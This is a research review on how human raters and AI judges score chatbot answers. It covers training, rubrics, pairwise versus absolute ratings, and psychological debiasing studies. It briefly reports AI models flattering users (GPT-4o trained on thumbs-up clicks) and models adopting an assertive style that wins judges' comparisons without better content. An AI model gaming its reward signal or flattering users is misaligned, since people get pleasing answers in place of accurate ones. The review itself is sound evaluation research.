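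If a rubric and a rival answer supply the same missing context, each should add less when the other is already there. Tests of AI judges provide some evidence of this. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project, tested how well eight models reproduced human grades for answers in 47 language varieties. Adding a detailed five-point rubric raised the models' scores by an average of 4.3 points when they saw one answer, but by only about 1 point when they saw two. The rival answer helped more than the rubric did, since all eight models did better with two answers and no rubric than with one answer and a rubric.

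### How laboratories prepare raters

OpenAI's early projects show how onboarding developed. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the contractor Scale AI handled quality control. The researchers later found that raters made the same choice as an author 44% of the time when judging the sentiment of a text and 38% of the time when judging summaries of Reddit posts. Guessing among the four options would have given 25% agreement.

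For the 2020 summarisation project, OpenAI hired and trained its own raters. For the scoring task, the researchers first scored a small batch themselves to find the confusing points, then wrote the instructions and tried them on a few people before bringing in more. For comparisons, 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement and show raters where they differed. Raters could ask questions in a chat room, at office hours or on video calls, and the team dismissed the weakest performers.

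Raters and researchers now agreed on 77% of a set of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. There were only two options this time, so guessing would have given 50%. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between raters and researchers on Reddit summaries rose from about 0.17 to 0.54, though the summaries had also changed. When the researchers discussed comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. That fits the view that most disagreement is about standards people can talk through, but the researchers' judgments were no longer independent after discussion.

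Later teams added entrance tests. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes screening candidates on how well they flagged sensitive content, how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers', and how well they replied to sensitive prompts. The soft cut-off was 75% agreement with the researchers. For Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), candidates took four tests. One had 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, and candidates passed if they matched the team's preferences on more than 26. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, notes that these tests were for people who wrote example answers and may not have applied to preference raters. It found nothing on the subject in Meta's later publications.

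Recent practice is easier to see in research projects. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes a compulsory calibration phase in which raters received individual reports on their errors and discussed difficult cases as a group. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) describes a week of onboarding followed by three weeks of work. Its handbook illustrated each type of flaw with one minor and one severe example. The researchers checked the work weekly and sent back ratings whose explanations suggested a misunderstanding. Whitehouse and colleagues screened more than 1,000 people and trained one or two experts per language, who advised the other raters and supplied reference grades.

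It is hard to say how common such care is, because some teams presumably train people without reporting it. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers on language technology. The papers mentioned annotator training for 18.7% of tasks and released the guidelines for 34.1%.

### Rubrics written for one prompt

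A general manual can't list what a good answer to a particular question contains, so some researchers now have experts write a separate rubric for every prompt. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,147 pairs of answers in *RubricBench*. Each rubric has 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions, usually 4 to 6, and each question checks one requirement. Two annotators independently drafted each rubric from the prompt alone, so that no answer could influence them, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts. The rubrics include requirements the user did not state outright, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly people.

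The researchers chose pairs likely to mislead a careless judge, such as pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two experienced human raters then judged 100 of the pairs with both expert rubrics and rubrics that Google's Gemini model had written. They picked the correct answer 92% of the time with the expert rubrics and 61% of the time with Gemini's. Guessing would give 50%. When Gemini was the judge, the figures were 83% and 54%.

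The effect on accuracy is large, and most studies of instructions don't measure accuracy. But the human raters always had a rubric, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from good rubrics helping them and how much from bad ones misleading them. There were also only two raters.

### When training changes little

In a pilot, Whitehouse and colleagues had people rate whether answers suited the local culture, and 75% of pairs of ratings fell within one point of each other on the five-point scale. After the team clarified the guidelines, the figure rose to 84% across the same five languages. Agreement rose from 74% to 92% in German but fell from 79% to 71% in Italian. The team had also rewritten the prompts and built a new rating tool, so the overall gain can't be attributed to the guidelines alone.

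*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) found less improvement. Its 25 participants, including psychologists, teachers and adolescents, looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again. Agreement corrected for chance rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, and the change was not statistically significant. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the psychologists and communication experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among everyone else.

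The annotators did become faster and more certain of their answers. Time per dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes, and average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5. A developer who relied on raters' own sense of progress would have overestimated how much they had learned. AI models did slightly better when they learned from the later labels. With 30 examples, one model's score rose from 0.521 to 0.536. But the test labels came from the same annotators, so the gain could partly reflect their labeling habits becoming more consistent.

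Advocates of training can reasonably reply that everyone in this study had a training session before the first round, so the comparison measures the effect of further practice. The organisers held a calibration meeting after the first 30 dialogues but discussed none of the texts, to avoid influencing particular judgements. OpenAI and the PLLuM team, in contrast, showed raters their own disagreements or errors. Practice without that kind of feedback may simply make people quicker at what they already do.

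Other results cast doubt on the value of selecting raters. The raters who passed InstructGPT's screening agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a group that had not been screened. The screening tested agreement with the researchers and sensitivity to harmful content, so lower agreement among the raters doesn't prove that it failed. In the 2020 summarisation project, excluding labels from raters who agreed less with the researchers did not make the reward model more accurate.

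Raters who agree more may not be more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which a procedure for clarifying a rubric made AI judges agree more with each other about summaries but did not detectably change their agreement with human experts. The result comes from AI judges, but human raters could also learn to apply a clear rule that doesn't capture what makes an answer good.

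### Unread manuals, discretion and blind spots

Raters can ignore instructions. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats this as an incentive problem, because careful work takes effort and the company can't observe how carefully a rater works. The usual remedy is to have experts check some of the labels, but the paper argues that this can require too many samples when the labels are preferences. Conscientious raters may also read the same instruction differently. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) found that vague instructions produced highly variable annotations and that adding examples did not solve the problem. Defenders of instruction can reply that this is evidence only against vague instructions, and point to the effect of detailed guidelines on Röttger and colleagues' annotators.

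People who prefer to change the task argue that making raters pass a test, or answer every question on a checklist before submitting, changes the task as well as the wording. That is fair, and per-prompt rubrics belong partly to both approaches. But in the RubricBench experiment, raters had a checklist in both conditions, and only its content differed. Even when an interface makes raters go through a checklist, someone still has to write a good one.

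Even detailed guidelines leave room for discretion. In its 2020 instructions, OpenAI told raters that there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one quality against another and that they would learn this through practice. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that gaps are inevitable and that personal biases can persist even where the guidance is explicit. Experts disagree too. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. After correcting for chance, agreement was higher for law (0.503) than for the arts (0.348). Still, comparing answers without guidelines leaves more to discretion, because raters must decide for themselves whether to favor brevity or detail.

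The most serious weakness of a rubric is that it covers only what its author thought of. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a request for sexualised writing about a real person. The expert rubric required a refusal, but the model-written one had a criterion for supplying the requested details and none for refusing, so anyone who followed it would have preferred the answer that complied. A rater without a rubric might well have chosen the refusal.

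An overall score lets raters account for anything the list omits. OpenAI's 2020 rubric had one, with instructions to include other qualities raters thought important. Rubric writers can also test a rubric on real answers before using it, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did in spot checks. They kept answers from the people drafting the rubrics so that the criteria wouldn't be tailored to particular answers, but needed answers afterwards to check whether the criteria worked.

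## The case for judging each answer alone

Most people who ask a chatbot a question read only one answer, so a rater who compares two is doing something most users don't do. People who favour absolute ratings argue that comparison exaggerates small differences and doesn't show whether either answer is any good. They also argue that a model can learn to win comparisons without giving better answers.

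### Differences that matter only side by side

*Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) describes someone choosing between an interesting job at $60,000 a year and a tedious one at $70,000. The extra $10,000 looks important while she compares the offers, but once she has taken a job, she lives on one salary and seldom thinks about the other. Distinction bias is the tendency, when comparing options, to overestimate how much a difference will matter to someone who experiences only one of them.

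In the main demonstration, 249 students imagined trying to sell a book of their own poems on campus. One group considered four possible outcomes together and predicted how happy each would make them, from 1 to 9. Four other groups considered one outcome each. The average ratings were:

| Buyers | Students who saw all four outcomes | Students who saw one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
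| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the outcomes expected to be 5.2 points happier with 240 buyers than with 80. Among students who saw only one outcome, the gap was 0.7 points and not statistically significant. The gap between no buyers and 80, however, was larger among students who saw only one.

Hsee and Zhang explain this by evaluability, the same idea that accounts for preference reversals. People who see one outcome can tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or bad. Their ratings change sharply near a reference point, such as selling no copies, and are nearly flat elsewhere. Comparison therefore inflates differences of degree more than differences between good and bad. It has little effect on familiar scales. When the outcome was a professor's grade for the book, the two sets of ratings were almost the same, because students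 know what an A or a C is worth.

In another of their studies, 243 students at a Chinese university could recall a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% of those who chose picked the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students got one of the two without choosing. On a scale from −4 to +4, those with the success and the small chocolate averaged 2.41, and those with the failure and the large chocolate averaged −0.71.

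Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the original studies with 824 online participants. The poem-book result replicated, but the result about how people feel after tasks involving lists of pleasant or unpleasant words did not. The team called the overall support mixed. The failure matters because people in the original word study actually did the tasks, whereas the poem book was imaginary.

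Better evidence comes from predictions that researchers could check. *The Impact of Joint versus Separate Prediction Mode on Forecasting Accuracy* (Imas, Jung and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which online workers earned either 2 or 10 cents for each link they found to a picture of an exotic flower, without knowing that the other rate existed. The better-paid workers supplied 2.6 more links on average. Forecasters who saw both rates predicted a difference of 8.4 links. When forecasters saw only one rate, the predictions for the two rates differed by 1.9 links, much closer to the actual difference.

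If raters overweight small differences in the same way, the Bradley-Terry formula will carry the error into the scores. Suppose 95 of 100 raters, seeing two answers side by side, prefer the one with tidier headings. The formula gives a score gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. In another pair, one answer contains a serious mistake that many raters miss, and only 60 of 100 prefer the correct answer. That gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The gap depends on how consistently raters choose one answer, which can differ greatly from how much the choice matters to a user.

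Hsee and Zhang advise against direct comparison only for options chosen for enjoyment. They write that a university admissions officer who wants the applicants with the most academic potential should compare them. A rater checking whether an answer is true or complete has a job more like the admissions officer's.

User satisfaction is also an unreliable standard. The thumbs-up clicks that probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery came from users judging a single reply. In the poem-book study, people who saw only one number gave nearly the same ratings for 240 buyers as for 80, though 240 is three times as many. A developer who wants thorough answers needs raters to notice such differences. Distinction bias is therefore a better argument against using comparisons to decide length or formatting than against using them to find omissions.

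### Each layout can mislead in its own way

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that judging options one at a time and judging them side by side are both unreliable. People who see one option neglect features they can't evaluate. People who see two have more information, but they may give too much weight to whatever the contrast makes obvious.

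A seller can exploit either weakness. The blog Conversable Economist, in a 2018 post with the same title, quotes Sunstein on how to do this. If customers see one product, the seller should display a strength they can judge, such as an intact cover, and describe any weakness in terms they can't judge, such as a distortion figure. If customers see two products, the seller should invite an easy comparison on something that sounds important, whether or not it will affect the buyer.

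In one of Sunstein's examples, one candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a conviction for a minor crime, while another would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. People rated the second candidate higher when they saw each separately, but preferred the first when they saw both together. There is no correct ranking of the two, so a campaign could present them in whichever way favours its candidate.

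Something similar can happen in AI training without anyone intending manipulation, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever raters reward. If raters score single answers, training can favor answers that sound fluent and confident, with little penalty for leaving things out. If they compare answers, it can favor the one that visibly offers more, perhaps an extra section or one more example. So Sunstein's argument counts against both absolute ratings and comparisons.

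He thinks the right layout depends on the goal. In his view, joint evaluation is often better in law and policy, but separate evaluation can keep some features from getting too much weight. He would prefer what he calls global evaluation when possible, though it often isn't. A rubric that describes the best and worst possible answers arguably approximates it with little effort, since it gives a rater who sees only one answer some idea of the full range.

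### The better answer may still be unacceptable

When two answers share an error, collecting more comparisons of them won't reveal it, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between their scores. Adding any number, c, to both leaves the prediction unchanged:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−((r_A + c) − (r_B + c)))) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so c can differ from prompt to prompt. If an answer about the Sun scores 1.2 and one about a medicine scores 0.9, the comparisons are no evidence that the first answers its question better. A real reward model uses the same network for every prompt, so its scores aren't completely arbitrary, but the labels don't determine what score makes an answer acceptable.

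Some decisions depend on that point, such as whether a chatbot should give its best answer or admit that it doesn't know. *DataMan* (2025), which describes a system for selecting text to train language models, has an AI model rate each document alone because every document above an acceptable standard should go in, however it ranks against the others. The paper adds that comparing N documents takes N × (N − 1) judgements, while rating them takes only N. That overstates the work involved in comparison, because judges don't have to compare every pair. The researchers who reviewed comparative judgement in schools thought ten comparisons per item were generally enough.

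Developers can keep comparisons and still try to recover the missing level of quality. The simplest way is to let raters reject both answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gave human raters six degrees of preference and a seventh option, "Neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that choosing a winner was pointless. But the researchers excluded those labels from their data, so the reward model learned nothing from them. The standard formula requires a winner in each pair, so a developer who wanted to use such labels would need another method, such as training a separate model to detect unacceptable answers.

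Another option is an anchor, an answer of known quality that raters compare with the others. If a specialist writes a barely acceptable answer and the developer fixes its score at 0, the formula becomes

P(A beats the anchor) = 1/(1 + exp(−r_A))

A score of 1.2 now means that about 77% of raters would prefer A to a barely acceptable answer, and a negative score means that most would not. But each prompt needs its own anchor, and the specialist, rather than the raters, must still judge in absolute terms whether that anchor is acceptable.

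Raters can also score each answer before choosing between them, as Wang and colleagues' raters did for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. Differences in helpfulness scores correlated strongly with the later preferences (0.90), but in 45.5% of pairs with equal scores, raters still consistently preferred one answer. Ratings therefore show how good each answer is, which comparisons leave out, while comparisons capture differences too small for a five-point scale. A reward model can learn from both. However, the study doesn't show how people rate an answer seen alone, because the raters always had both answers in front of them.

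Supporters of comparison can rightly point out that training often doesn't need an absolute measure of quality. The algorithm moves the model towards the better of its own answers to a prompt, and adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change which is better. But a developer does need an absolute measure to decide whether any of the answers is fit to show a user.

They can also point out that absolute ratings provide a common level only if raters share a scale. One rater's 3 may be another's 4, and the students who knew nothing about Jane's entrance exam rated her best and worst scores nearly the same. Judging answers alone therefore relies heavily on the written standards that advocates of instruction recommend.

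### Winning on style

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested how easily irrelevant features sway AI judges. They first recorded which of two chatbot answers each judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change facts or correct mistakes. The judges' preference flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers again, but in only 9% when they scored each answer alone. The three styles had almost the same effect, and large judges were no more resistant than small ones.

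A flip may correct a wrong first preference, so the researchers also used 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. In some pairs, both answers followed every rule and differed only in style. Judges who scored these answers separately gave both the same mark in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge, while those who compared them declared a tie in only 2% to 7%.

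In other pairs, one answer broke a rule. Judges usually identified that answer as the worse one when it was written in a neutral tone, whether they compared the two answers or scored each separately. When the researchers made the rule-breaking answer more assertive, accuracy fell sharply for comparisons but stayed about the same for separate scores.

The effect was large enough to change a ranking of models. The researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, and those models rose considerably when judges compared answers but moved less when judges scored them separately. Training can exploit a judge in a similar way, because a model is likely to adopt an assertive tone if that tone wins comparisons.

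However, scores can be stable because the judge hardly distinguishes between answers. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025), an AI judge rated from 1 to 5 how closely a text matched a writer's style. Most texts got the same rating and so counted as ties, and the judge's accuracy was 55% on one collection and 20% on another. Distractions are unlikely to change such a judge's scores, but the scores are of little use. The separate scores in Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test did identify the worse answer, so insensitivity can't fully explain their result. But formatting rules are unusually easy to check one by one, and the same judges might be worse at assessing an answer's reasoning.

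In other tests, AI judges did better when they compared answers, or about equally well either way. In the MENLO project, Whitehouse and colleagues found that comparing answers made AI judges up to 18 percentage points better at predicting which one people preferred. Judges that saw only one answer remained about 15 points behind on average even when given a few worked examples. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference overall in how well the two methods matched human judgements, although one model did clearly better on one quality when it scored replies separately.

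These findings may be compatible, because Tripathi and colleagues rewrote answers to mislead the judge and the other two studies did not. Comparison may work better on ordinary answers and worse on answers that training has shaped to win comparisons. None of the three studies tests this explanation, but if it is right, a format could do well in a one-off evaluation and then perform badly as a training signal.

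The 35% and 9% figures come from four openly available AI models and shouldn't be taken as estimates for people. Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people also showed a bias towards assertive answers, but that research didn't examine whether comparison makes the bias worse. The hiring experiment by Bohnet and colleagues suggests comparison could reduce bias, since it made employers rely less on gender, but those employers had test scores to go by. Raters who can't easily tell which of two answers is more accurate may fall back on style, as the AI judges did.

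### Position and near-ties

Comparing answers also means putting them in an order, which can bias the judge. Researchers test for this position bias by swapping the answers and asking the judge again. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the largest of three Google models chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that order alone decided between 8% and 84% of AI judges' choices, depending on the model, with a median of 40%. Showing an AI judge every pair in both orders stops position from favouring either answer but doubles the number of judgements.

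Position bias appears much smaller in people. Wang and colleagues' human raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Position may explain little of that gap, because the second answers also had higher helpfulness scores by a similar margin. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgements of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Excluding ties, raters chose the first answer 58% to 64% of the time on four of five criteria, but better models may have supplied more of the first answers. Neither dataset isolates the effect of position. Since randomising the order takes almost no effort, position bias is a weak reason to stop asking people for comparisons.

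Near-equal answers are harder to compare. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair, and on 28% of the pairs, more than a fifth differed. When the same models scored each answer separately, the average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet in comparisons the models usually named a winner. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, so verdicts on ordinary pairs should be steadier.

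The Bradley-Terry formula predicts some instability. If two answers are equally good, each should win half the time, and the average of many verdicts will correctly show almost no gap. Instability becomes a problem when a developer collects one verdict per pair and treats it as settled. Scoring each answer once wouldn't avoid this. Yagubyan estimates that a single score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, several times the gaps between the answers.

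Human raters also split over close pairs. Wang and colleagues did not let their raters call two answers equally good, hoping to make them look harder for differences. The raters' choices still cancelled out in 22% of pairs, which the researchers excluded from the training data.

Mikhailov and colleagues did allow ties, and their raters declared one on truthfulness in 72.4% of pairs but on overall quality in only 13.8%. So in at least 58% of pairs, raters saw no difference in truthfulness but still picked an overall winner. They may have had good reasons, since one of two equally truthful answers can be more relevant or more natural. But a developer who has only the overall choice can't tell these wins from wins on accuracy. With separate ratings for truthfulness, both answers would have received the same mark.

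## Instruction and task design compared directly

Few researchers have compared better instructions with a better interface on the same judgement. Most of the evidence comes from psychologists who wanted to stop people favouring what they already believed, though two recent AI projects studied tasks closer to the rater's job.

### A plea for fairness or a question to ask

People tend to accept evidence that suits them and find fault with evidence that doesn't. Stafford's *How to overcome bias* describes two possible explanations. If people believe what they want to believe, they need a better motive, which an appeal to fairness might supply. If they already want the truth but fail to imagine how things could be otherwise, they need a method for doing so.

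*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested both remedies in two experiments. In one, people with strong views for or against the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. In an earlier study of this kind, both camps had become more extreme, even after reading research that contradicted them. This time, some participants received a general instruction to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror weighing all the evidence. Others received a procedural instruction to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

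According to Stafford, people who received the appeal to fairness were as biased as the participants in the earlier study. Those who considered the opposite did not rate studies that supported their views more highly than studies that challenged them, and their views did not become more extreme.

The other experiment dealt with impressions of personality. Someone who suspects that a new acquaintance is outgoing, for example, may look mainly for signs of it. Here too, considering the opposite reduced this bias more than the appeal to fairness did.

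Lord and colleagues prompted people to consider the opposite in two ways: by explicitly instructing them to do so, and by changing the materials so that the opposite possibility stood out. The study's main finding was that considering the opposite worked better than an appeal to fairness, which failed. This finding doesn't show that changing the materials works better than the explicit instruction. It does favor guidelines that tell raters what to ask themselves, which resemble the instruction that worked, over guidelines that tell them to be impartial.

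Participants' attempts to do what they thought the researcher wanted are unlikely to explain this result, because the appeal to fairness stated the desired outcome openly and the more successful instruction didn't mention it. A more serious limitation is that less biased judgments aren't necessarily more accurate.

The question is easy to apply when rating AI answers. A rater who likes the fluent explanation for July could ask whether the same explanation would have seemed convincing if it had ended with January.

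### Teaching people to ignore a believable conclusion

Specific instructions can fail too. People often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion, a tendency that psychologists call belief bias. For example, some spaniels are brown, but this doesn't follow from the premises that all spaniels are dogs and some dogs are brown, since the brown dogs might all be of other breeds. A rater makes the same mistake by approving a faulty explanation because it ends with the right month.

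Three experiments published in 1994 tested whether instructions could reduce belief bias. An earlier experiment had suggested that instructions could help if they stressed that a valid conclusion must follow necessarily from the premises. The bias persisted in the first new experiment, which used instructions of this kind, and in the second, which repeated the earlier procedure exactly. The third used elaborated instructions that did not specifically mention logical necessity, and these reduced the bias. From all the evidence, the researchers concluded that elaborated instructions can weaken belief bias but not eliminate it.

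The instruction that named the relevant principle was the unreliable one, which would have been hard to predict without a trial. Guideline writers therefore have good reason to test their wording on known examples, as interface designers test a layout.

### Two reasons why a number is wrong

Later researchers made considering the opposite more concrete by asking people to write down reasons. Many of them studied anchoring, in which seeing a number pulls a later estimate towards it. One theory is that the number brings to mind facts that fit it. A high asking price for a used car, for instance, makes a buyer think of the new tyres and overlook the rust. Writing down reasons against the number should bring the overlooked facts to mind.

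In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this with experts in a real-world setting and found that listing arguments against the anchor reduced its effect. A further study found that the effects of the anchor and the arguments were additive, meaning the arguments shifted estimates by about the same amount whether the anchor was high or low. This suggests that the arguments counteracted the anchor's effect without eliminating it.

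*Magic of Figures*, which reviews work on anchoring, reports that financial incentives and detailed information about the effect usually fail to protect people from it. It lists two methods that can help: giving people good arguments against the anchor, and asking them to find such arguments themselves. The first corresponds to a rival-answer display and the second to a procedural instruction.

The largest of these tests is *Designing to Debias* (2020), in which Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues recruited 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. Participants set a maximum number of days for answering citizens' emails and rated an employee's performance from 0 to 100. Each scenario contained a low or a high anchor. Half the participants first had to give two reasons why the anchor was inappropriate. The average answers were:

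| Judgement | Anchor | No reasons | Two reasons against the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer an email | Low | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Days to answer an email | High | 23.7 | 19.0 |
| Performance rating | Low | 69.7 | 71.7 |
| Performance rating | High | 88.2 | 81.6 |

All four averages moved away from the anchor, by 0.23 to 0.76 standard deviations. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups shrank by 31% for emails and 47% for performance ratings. That is a useful gain from a few lines of text, but more than half of the anchor's effect remained.

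However, the prompt told people whether the anchor was too high or too low, so some of them may have just followed that hint. A developer who doesn't know which AI answers are wrong can't reliably give raters such a hint. Asking raters to explain what is wrong with every answer may lower their opinion of correct answers too.

### Whether a compulsory text box is an instruction

Nagtegaal and colleagues divide remedies for bias into those that modify the environment and those that modify the decision maker, and they place their own in the second group. But their survey software would not let participants continue until they had filled in the boxes, so in this report's terms their remedy is a structural change as well as a procedural instruction.

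Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) classified a very similar intervention the opposite way. In *Creating Convergence*, they asked people to list the weaknesses in their own side of a legal dispute, and wrote that "the task was restructured". This disagreement shows that the two positions differ little once an instruction requires a written response.

In Babcock and colleagues' experiment, 98 business students worked in pairs as the plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Everyone read the same 27 pages of evidence and predicted how much a judge had awarded, with money or course credit as a reward for a good guess. Plaintiffs predicted an average of $4,676 more than defendants when students first listed the weaknesses in their own case, compared with $21,783 more without this step. Listing weaknesses also reduced the share of pairs that failed to negotiate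 a settlement from 35% to 4%.

In earlier work, members of the same team told disputants about the bias without asking them to do anything, and this changed neither the bias nor the rate of settlement. People who had heard about the bias expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. A guideline warning that raters favour long answers could fail in the same way, if each rater assumes that it applies to the others.

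Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, repeated the exercise with 468 law students, who acted as the parties' lawyers. The students answered two questions: how much the judge would award, and what amount would be fair regardless of the judge. The figures below show how much more the plaintiff's lawyers named than the defendant's:

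| Question | No exercise | After listing weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| What will the judge award? | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| What amount would be fair? | $16,351 | $15,684 |

Listing weaknesses removed the bias from predictions but barely changed opinions about fairness. Although the gap in predictions was only marginally significant to begin with, which left less bias to remove, the exercise's effects on the two questions differed significantly.

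If people who rate AI answers behave similarly, a step like this will help more when they are asked which answer is correct than when they are asked which one they prefer. A student who has listed five weaknesses in her client's case can still think her client deserves the money. Likewise, a rater who has thought of several objections to a chatty answer can still prefer it, and may be justified in doing so.

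The students worked online without supervision, yet only seven people who received the prompt failed to list any weaknesses, and most of the others wrote sensible ones. The researchers excluded those seven, so the results cover only people who did the exercise. The students were completing a single piece of coursework, and a paid rater on the two-hundredth task of the week might be less conscientious.

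The exercise may also be less effective when people have more at stake. Stark and Milyavsky describe a failed attempt to repeat the result with practising lawyers and their real cases. The researchers who ran it suggested that people are harder to correct when they are more invested in a case. Most raters have no personal stake in either answer, so the student results may be the better guide for them, except on political or moral questions where raters hold strong views.

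### When more reasons make things worse

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), found that asking for ten reasons rather than two increased hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was predictable once it is known. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some were then told who had won; half of them heard that it was the British and half that it was the Gurkhas.

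In the first experiment, 56 students estimated the chance of the war going the other way. Students who did not know the outcome gave either side an average chance of 55%. Among students who knew the outcome, those who listed two ways the other side could have won put its chance at 45%, which was not significantly different from 55%. Those asked to list ten ways put it at 24%.

A second experiment, with 79 students, added a group who knew the outcome but listed nothing. This time everyone estimated how likely the actual winner had been to win:

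| Condition | Estimated chance that the winner would win |
|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 48% |
| Knew it, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew it, asked for two alternatives | 54% |
| Knew it, asked for ten alternatives | 68% |

Trying to think of ten alternatives produced more bias than doing nothing. Sanna and colleagues argue that people draw conclusions from how hard the task feels, so someone who struggles after the fourth idea infers that there can't be many ways the war could have gone differently. The students' reports support this. They rated listing ten thoughts as much harder than listing two, and those who found the task harder gave the actual outcome a higher probability. Students asked for ten thoughts listed only about seven on average in the first experiment and nine in the second.

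Designers often conclude from this study that they should ask for two reasons. Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for two after noticing in informal trials that people slowed down at the third, and they cite Sanna and colleagues as showing that two reasons reduce hindsight bias. The evidence for that benefit is weaker than the evidence against asking for ten. In the only direct comparison, the drop from 58% to 54% was not statistically significant, but each group had only about 20 people, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit. Nagtegaal and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence that two reasons can help.

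A later paper, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, reports the same backfire when people tried to list 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have turned out differently. The backfire did not occur when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, and the results then tended in the opposite direction.

This is a problem for rating because a rater who feels well informed is more likely to treat a failure to think of reasons for January as evidence for July, whereas someone who knows they lack knowledge of astronomy may disregard it. Displaying a rival answer avoids this problem by supplying the argument, but that argument could be misleading.

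### Showing, training and rewording on one preference task

The psychology experiments used questions about wars and lawsuits. The driving-game experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are closer to AI training because they tested a display, training and rewording on the kind of comparison that a learning algorithm uses. In the game, the vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants saw pairs of short paths and chose between them.

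The researchers wanted people to choose according to a particular formula. One was the Bradley-Terry formula, with the total points on each path in place of the hidden scores. Another used regret, the number of points that a path throws away compared with the best possible play. Less regret is better, so the order is reversed:

P(path 1 preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(G₂ − G₁)))

where G₁ and G₂ are the amounts of regret.

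The two formulas can make very different predictions. Suppose path 1 makes three moves directly away from the destination and collects two coins, while path 2 makes three moves straight towards it and collects none. Path 1 has a total of −1 and path 2 has −3, so the first formula predicts that about 88% of choices favour path 1. But the vehicle on path 1 must drive back, so the detour adds six moves in exchange for two coins. Its regret is therefore 4, while path 2 has none, and the regret formula predicts that only about 2% of choices favour path 1. An algorithm that assumes one formula while people follow the other will learn the wrong thing from their choices.

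The researchers compared each intervention with a group that did not receive it:

| Intervention | People in each group | Closer to the total-points formula? | Closer to the regret formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each path's total or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to use the formula | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train them, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Slight shift, not significant |

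The display worked even though nobody told participants to use the numbers on it. The trained groups learned to calculate the relevant quantity, saw a worked example and practised with feedback. The reworded questions were short. The ordinary question was "Which path do you prefer?" The question aimed at total points was which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the one aimed at regret was which path reflected "better decision-making".

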